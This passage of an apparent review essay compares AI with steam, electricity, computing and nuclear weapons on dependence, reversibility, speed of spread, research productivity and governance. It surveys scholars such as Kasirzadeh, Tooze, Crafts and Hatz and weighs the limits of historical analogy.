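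The school restrictions are a better test of dependence. In September, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils. These restrictions, in the two largest school districts in the United States, show that public authorities can still restrict a popular technology. But schools still have the teachers and books they used before, and pupils may continue to use AI at home. A ban would be much harder for a hospital that had replaced its specialists with AI.

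These reversals are evidence against any claim that dependence is already irreversible everywhere, but they don't show that it will stay reversible. Kasirzadeh expects local recoveries even if societies are becoming more fragile overall. That is reasonable, but recoveries alone can't test a theory that is compatible with all of them. The theory should also predict that recoveries will become rarer or more difficult.

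Outages can help show whether an organization is becoming more dependent on AI. Suppose AI does a fifth of a hospital's work in both 2026 and 2028, but a day without it reduces the hospital's output by 5% in 2026 and 30% in 2028. The hospital has become more dependent on AI even though it uses it no more than before. If the loss stays at 5%, staff can still take over most of the AI's work.

### Resistance and the example of electricity

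Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies sliding towards disaster with little opposition. New technologies have often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Fear of advanced AI could lead people to restrict it before it arrives. Strict European rules might also preserve skills and institutions that disappear elsewhere.

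Jedlička is right that damping feedback deserves more attention, but goes too far in saying that the two accounts leave it out. Kasirzadeh asks when such feedback would become too weak to contain a crisis. Resistance may also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only brief direct effects and that suppressed revolts can strengthen those in power.

Another objection is that societies can still govern a technology they cannot give up, as they have with electricity. Few cities could function for long without it, yet governments regulate the companies that supply it, and Britain's Parliament reorganised the whole industry in 1926.

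Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns a dependence on AI that would make governments and companies less dependent on people. Electrification left them dependent on people, and gave some workers more power. In the winter of 1973–74, British coal miners cut supplies to power stations, and the government restricted much of industry to a three-day week before losing an election. AI that could do most work would weaken such leverage. For now, AI still depends on people who make chips, build data centres and run power stations, and they could refuse to work.

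## How do scholars compare AI with earlier technologies on these properties?

Scholars compare AI with steam, electricity, computing and nuclear weapons, but each comparison relies on a different property. Those who compare AI with electricity usually mean that it will spread slowly through the whole economy, while those who compare it with nuclear weapons usually mean that it is dangerous and hard to reverse, and both could be right. Few of these comparisons use measurements, and those that do mostly concern how fast a technology spreads.

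*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its risks, the Industrial Revolution in how it reorganises work, and the last fifty years of computing in how it develops.

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object that people who compare AI with an earlier technology often don't say which property they mean. Someone who calls AI the new printing press could mean that it spreads information widely, weakens established authorities or changes culture quickly. They also distinguish consequences that follow from how a technology works from those that depend on people's choices. A printing press necessarily produces identical copies, but it helped to split the Catholic Church only because people translated religious texts and local princes protected the reformers.

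The same distinction applies to AI. Copies of a model necessarily share its flaws, but companies don't have to depend on the same few models.

### Gradual change or the replacement of labour

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, describes two paths that AI could follow. AI is beginning to look like a general-purpose technology, the kind that usually transforms economies, armies and politics gradually and unevenly. But if it eventually replaced human labour in most fields, it would be a revolutionary technology, with the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution as its closest precedents. AI could follow the first path for years and then move to the second.

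Much of the reassurance people draw from history depends on AI staying on the first path. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from an American technology think tank, points out that two centuries of great inventions have not caused widespread job losses or made people less valuable. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, likewise finds that the First Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for a technology severely harming workers' living standards. But in those cases machines took over some tasks and left people plenty of others.

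Horses remained useful throughout the age of steam, partly because they were needed to haul goods to and from railway stations. Then cars and tractors took over nearly all their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. In a paper he presented at the Hoover Institution, Matthew Lowenstein uses the decline of horses to argue that trade would not protect people from a superintelligent AI. Two parties can usually gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but a horse is no longer worth keeping once its work earns less than its feed costs.

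The comparison has limits because people, unlike horses, can vote and own property. Still, both lessons come from the same two centuries of history. Whether today's workers are more like past workers or like horses depends on how much human work AI will be able to do, and we can't learn that from the historical record.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) grade technologies on three levels by how much they change society. At every level the change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has.

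| Level | What changes | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One important field | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress, such as income and health | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

This scale lets people discuss large effects without first agreeing on whether AI matches human intelligence. But it measures the size of a change, not its mechanism. A society might keep a technology because of hysteresis, or because nothing better has come along, as with electric motors in factories.

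Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI might reach the highest level of transformation without passing through the lower ones, which would otherwise serve as warnings. Nuclear weapons, by comparison, never led to a broader transformation.

### Tools that speed up invention

Another group of scholars asks whether AI makes research more productive. Crafts argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered less for the economic growth it brought at the time than for the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. AI could be the basis for a Fourth Industrial Revolution if it does the same.

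*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces adopted it, but growth returned to its earlier rate once every workplace had it. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept improving and led to new products and factory layouts, so its benefits came in successive waves. The microscope made researchers more productive, which can raise growth for much longer.

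Suppose an invention like the light bulb raises productivity by 10% over ten years and then has no further effect. A research tool that raises annual growth from 1% to 1.2% adds only 2% over the same ten years, but its total gain matches the invention's after about 48 years and keeps growing.

Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They caution that the benefits of older information technology, which contributed to past growth, are fading, so AI has to replace them before it can raise growth above its usual rate.

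A research tool's effect on growth may also fade. In Jones's equation, a one-off improvement in research raises growth only temporarily if ideas keep getting harder to find. The tool has to keep improving for the effect to last.

Research tools differ in how directly they contribute to their own improvement. Microscopes helped biologists far more than they helped lens makers. The feedback loop is more direct for computers, which helped engineers design better computers, and for AI, which helps researchers develop better AI.

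Batten (2026), writing on a blog for Bank of England staff, says that information and communication technology was the only technology before AI that was both widely used and improved research. Steam arrived alongside systematic experimentation, and electricity alongside the industrial research laboratory, but in both cases the technology was separate from the new way of inventing.

Batten also looks for signs that AI is following the path of computing, which first raised productivity in the industries that produced it. In Britain, computer programming and consultancy added 0.10 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 2023–25, compared with 0.01 in 2010–19. Industries that used more AI also tended to increase their contributions, but differences in AI use explained only about a tenth of the variation. Batten acknowledges that this correlation doesn't show that AI was the cause.

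### What counts as one technology?

These comparisons treat AI as a single invention, like the steam engine. Vannuccini and Prytkova prefer to treat it as a large technical system with four components: algorithms, computing power, data and the structure of the problem the AI is working on. Each has its own suppliers, rules and pace of development. For example, a few large manufacturers dominate chip production, while the market for data is opaque. On this view, AI is better compared to the whole electricity supply system, which could grow only as fast as its slowest-developing part allowed.

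They wrote in 2021 that neural networks were tied to particular tasks, with few exceptions. That part of their description is out of date, because one language model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. This makes AI look more like a general-purpose technology than it did then. It still needs chips and data, so it can also count as a large technical system.

AI might also be several technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that the agricultural and industrial revolutions seem to have resulted from clusters of inventions, since no single invention clearly caused either one. They think AI may be unusual because one underlying method produces a whole cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. If so, it would be fairer to compare AI with the steam engine, spinning machines, ironworks and railways together than with the steam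 engine alone.

Perez (2024) treats AI as part of the larger revolution in information technology. Synthetic materials such as nylon had almost unlimited uses and spread to every industry, but Perez likewise considers them a revolutionary technology within a larger revolution.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare AI models with pictures and writing, which let people use information that others have accumulated. They think it is a mistake to see the models primarily as intelligent agents. The comparison fits a chatbot that summarises what people have written, but it fits less well when AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision or prove new theorems.

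### Tooze's case against familiar parallels

The historian Adam Tooze is suspicious of such comparisons. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people facing an uncertain future tend to choose parallels with a comforting end, such as the defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of the nuclear arms race. These parallels can lead people to underestimate both the danger and how new their situation is.

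Tooze's main example is the popular comparison between the AI race and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The government paid for the bomb, whereas AI depends on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". Tooze adds a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash.

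Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, quotes a press report that investment in data centres and related infrastructure is projected to total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of American output a year. According to the report, spending on data centres exceeds spending on the canals, railways and electricity grid combined.

But railways were also closely tied to financial markets. Fortune (2026) describes how American companies built duplicate lines and laid track through thinly populated states, often with European money. By autumn 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke was raising money for one of the largest projects when his bank failed in September 1873, setting off a financial panic. Dependence on investors distinguishes AI from the Manhattan Project, but not from railways.

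Tooze suggests that we may be in a "mash-up" of familiar stories, one that combines the danger of a weapon with the finances of a bubble. This combination would matter if investors' potential losses made governments unwilling to stop a dangerous project. OpenAI's 11-day pause didn't test whether that would happen, because it was too short to threaten the industry's finances.

Scholars also use historical parallels as warnings. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and finds that many of the lessons concern what would not work. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A proposal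 that preserves one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason.

Differences between AI and nuclear technology can also be useful. Some scholars would control advanced chips as governments control uranium. Hatz reports that these scholars acknowledge two problems: chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and a developer can release a trained model for others to use. Nuclear weapons have no direct equivalent to releasing a model.

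### The case for continuity

Many economic historians expect AI to follow the usual pattern of earlier technologies. Kishtainy thinks it may prove as important as steam or electricity but will take time to have its full effect. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, also expects it to take "quite a while", at least by the standards of financial markets. EconoFact notes that many earlier technologies went through a boom and bust before they became foundational, so a crash in AI shares would not show that the technology had failed.

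*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) makes the opposite argument about speed, pointing out that steam and electricity took decades to spread, while companies can distribute AI around the world almost instantly. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion is a good reply, because a company can receive new software in a minute and take years to reorganise around it.

The case for continuity with earlier technologies is fairly strong when it concerns how slowly organisations change. It is weaker for jobs and wages, because those precedents apply only if people still have work that AI can't do.

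### Five technologies compared

The table below compares AI with four earlier technologies. "Measured" means someone has counted or estimated the property, or recorded an example in detail. "Argued" means documents or theory support the entry without a measurement. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Property | Steam | Electricity | Computing | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
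| Self-improvement | Engines helped supply coal and iron for more engines (argued) | New customers lowered the price, which attracted more (argued) | Progress in chips too weak to sustain itself (measured) | Success attracted funding for military research (argued) | About 60% of the strength needed to sustain acceleration (measured roughly) |
| Speed of spread | 18 years for Watt engines to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual number in a county (measured) | 30 years from under 5% to nearly 80% of factory power (measured) | Three years for personal computers to reach 20% of American adults (measured) | About 60 years to reach nine countries (measured) | Two years to reach 40% of American adults (measured) |
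| Emergent behaviour | Railway manias (argued) | Power swings across a whole grid (measured) | Pricing programs that learned not to compete (measured) | Mutual deterrence (argued) | Teams of agents less safe than one agent (measured in experiments) |
| Cascades | Railway panic of 1873 (argued) | Power cuts of widely varying size (measured) | Stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 (measured) | Escalation to nuclear war (unknown) | Failures that spread between organisations (unknown) |
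| Reversibility | Some Cornish mines seem to have given up their engines (argued) | Giving it up would probably cost many lives (argued) | No large economy has tried to give it up (unknown) | Countries can disarm, but the knowledge remains (argued) | Short pauses are possible, but lasting dependence is untested (unknown) |

The power swings entry refers to oscillations between distant groups of generators, which engineers recorded in western North America just before the blackout of 10 August 1996. The nuclear entry for self-improvement comes from Jedlička, who describes how the success of the Manhattan Project encouraged governments and businesses to spend more on science with military uses. South Africa disarmed by dismantling its six nuclear bombs around 1990, but its engineers still knew how to build them.

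The entries in a row often use different units. The speeds for steam, electricity and nuclear weapons are measured in engines, factory power and countries, so we can't rank them. Personal computers and AI are measured on the same scale, but a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did. The measurements of self-improvement in chips and AI both have a threshold of 1, but are calculated differently.

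The comparison also depends on how examples are classified. The pricing programs that learned not to compete are listed under computing because they could do only one job. Counting them as AI would weaken computing's entry for emergent behaviour. The table leaves out the chain reaction inside a nuclear bomb, in which each split atom causes more than one other to split (a reproduction number R above 1), because the table covers effects on society rather than how a technology works internally.

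The unknowns for AI mostly concern cascades and reversibility, which can take a long time to observe. An observer in 1830 would have had the same gaps in knowledge about steam, since the railway panic did not come until 1873. These gaps are therefore not evidence that AI is safe or unusual.

### How much can a few past cases tell us?

Few technologies have been as important as electricity. Suppose the effects of steam, electricity and computing all took decades. One simple way to estimate the chance that the next major technology will be an exception uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Each slow technology adds a red ball, so after three the urn holds four red balls and one black, and the chance of an exception is one in five.

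Baily and colleagues list 16 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. If all of them were slow, the same method would give a chance of one in 18. But they count the steam engine separately from the railway, and the car separately from the engine that powers it, so the 16 cases are not independent and the result depends heavily on who makes the list.

Historians also make such lists with hindsight. They include the technologies that changed the world and leave out most of those that people wrongly expected to do so. This makes it hard to know how often a technology that looked as promising as AI turned out to matter little.

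A writer can also make AI look slower or faster than steam by choosing when to start counting. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam had its greatest effect on British growth about a century after Watt's invention. That delay becomes about 160 years if we count from Newcomen's first engine in 1712, and about 20 if we count from the spread of high-pressure steam after 1850. Similarly, AI is 70 years old if we start with the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, and four if we start with ChatGPT.

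Nuclear weapons are a single case, and Hatz notes that we cannot see from history what would have happened otherwise. Scholars can partly address this by comparing places within each case. For example, British counties adopted steam power at different times, and Japan and America electrified their factories under different conditions. Such comparisons can show what sped up or delayed a technology's adoption, but not whether the next technology will be similar.

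People can also misjudge the shape of a trend. Suppose 1% of potential users have adopted a technology, and that share roughly doubles each year at first. If growth is exponential, the share reaches 8% after three years. If it follows an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches 100%, the share reaches 7.5%. That difference is easy to miss, but after six years the two figures are 64% and 39%.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives examples of both mistakes. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had earlier extrapolated from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use has since reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising.

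They argue that disagreements about AI often come from such assumptions about history rather than from technical knowledge. People who expect a transformation tend to assume that progress will keep accelerating, while sceptics often assume that bottlenecks will slow it down. People also disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, but this question matters less now than when they wrote, because AI can solve open problems in mathematics whether or not we call it intelligent.

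Adams was wrong about 2025, and many others have wrongly believed they lived at a turning point. But the people who thought in 1945 that the atomic bomb had changed war between great powers were largely right. Hatz describes how, in the years that followed, governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology, an idea that would normally have seemed extreme. So a widespread belief that AI is unprecedented is weak evidence either way.
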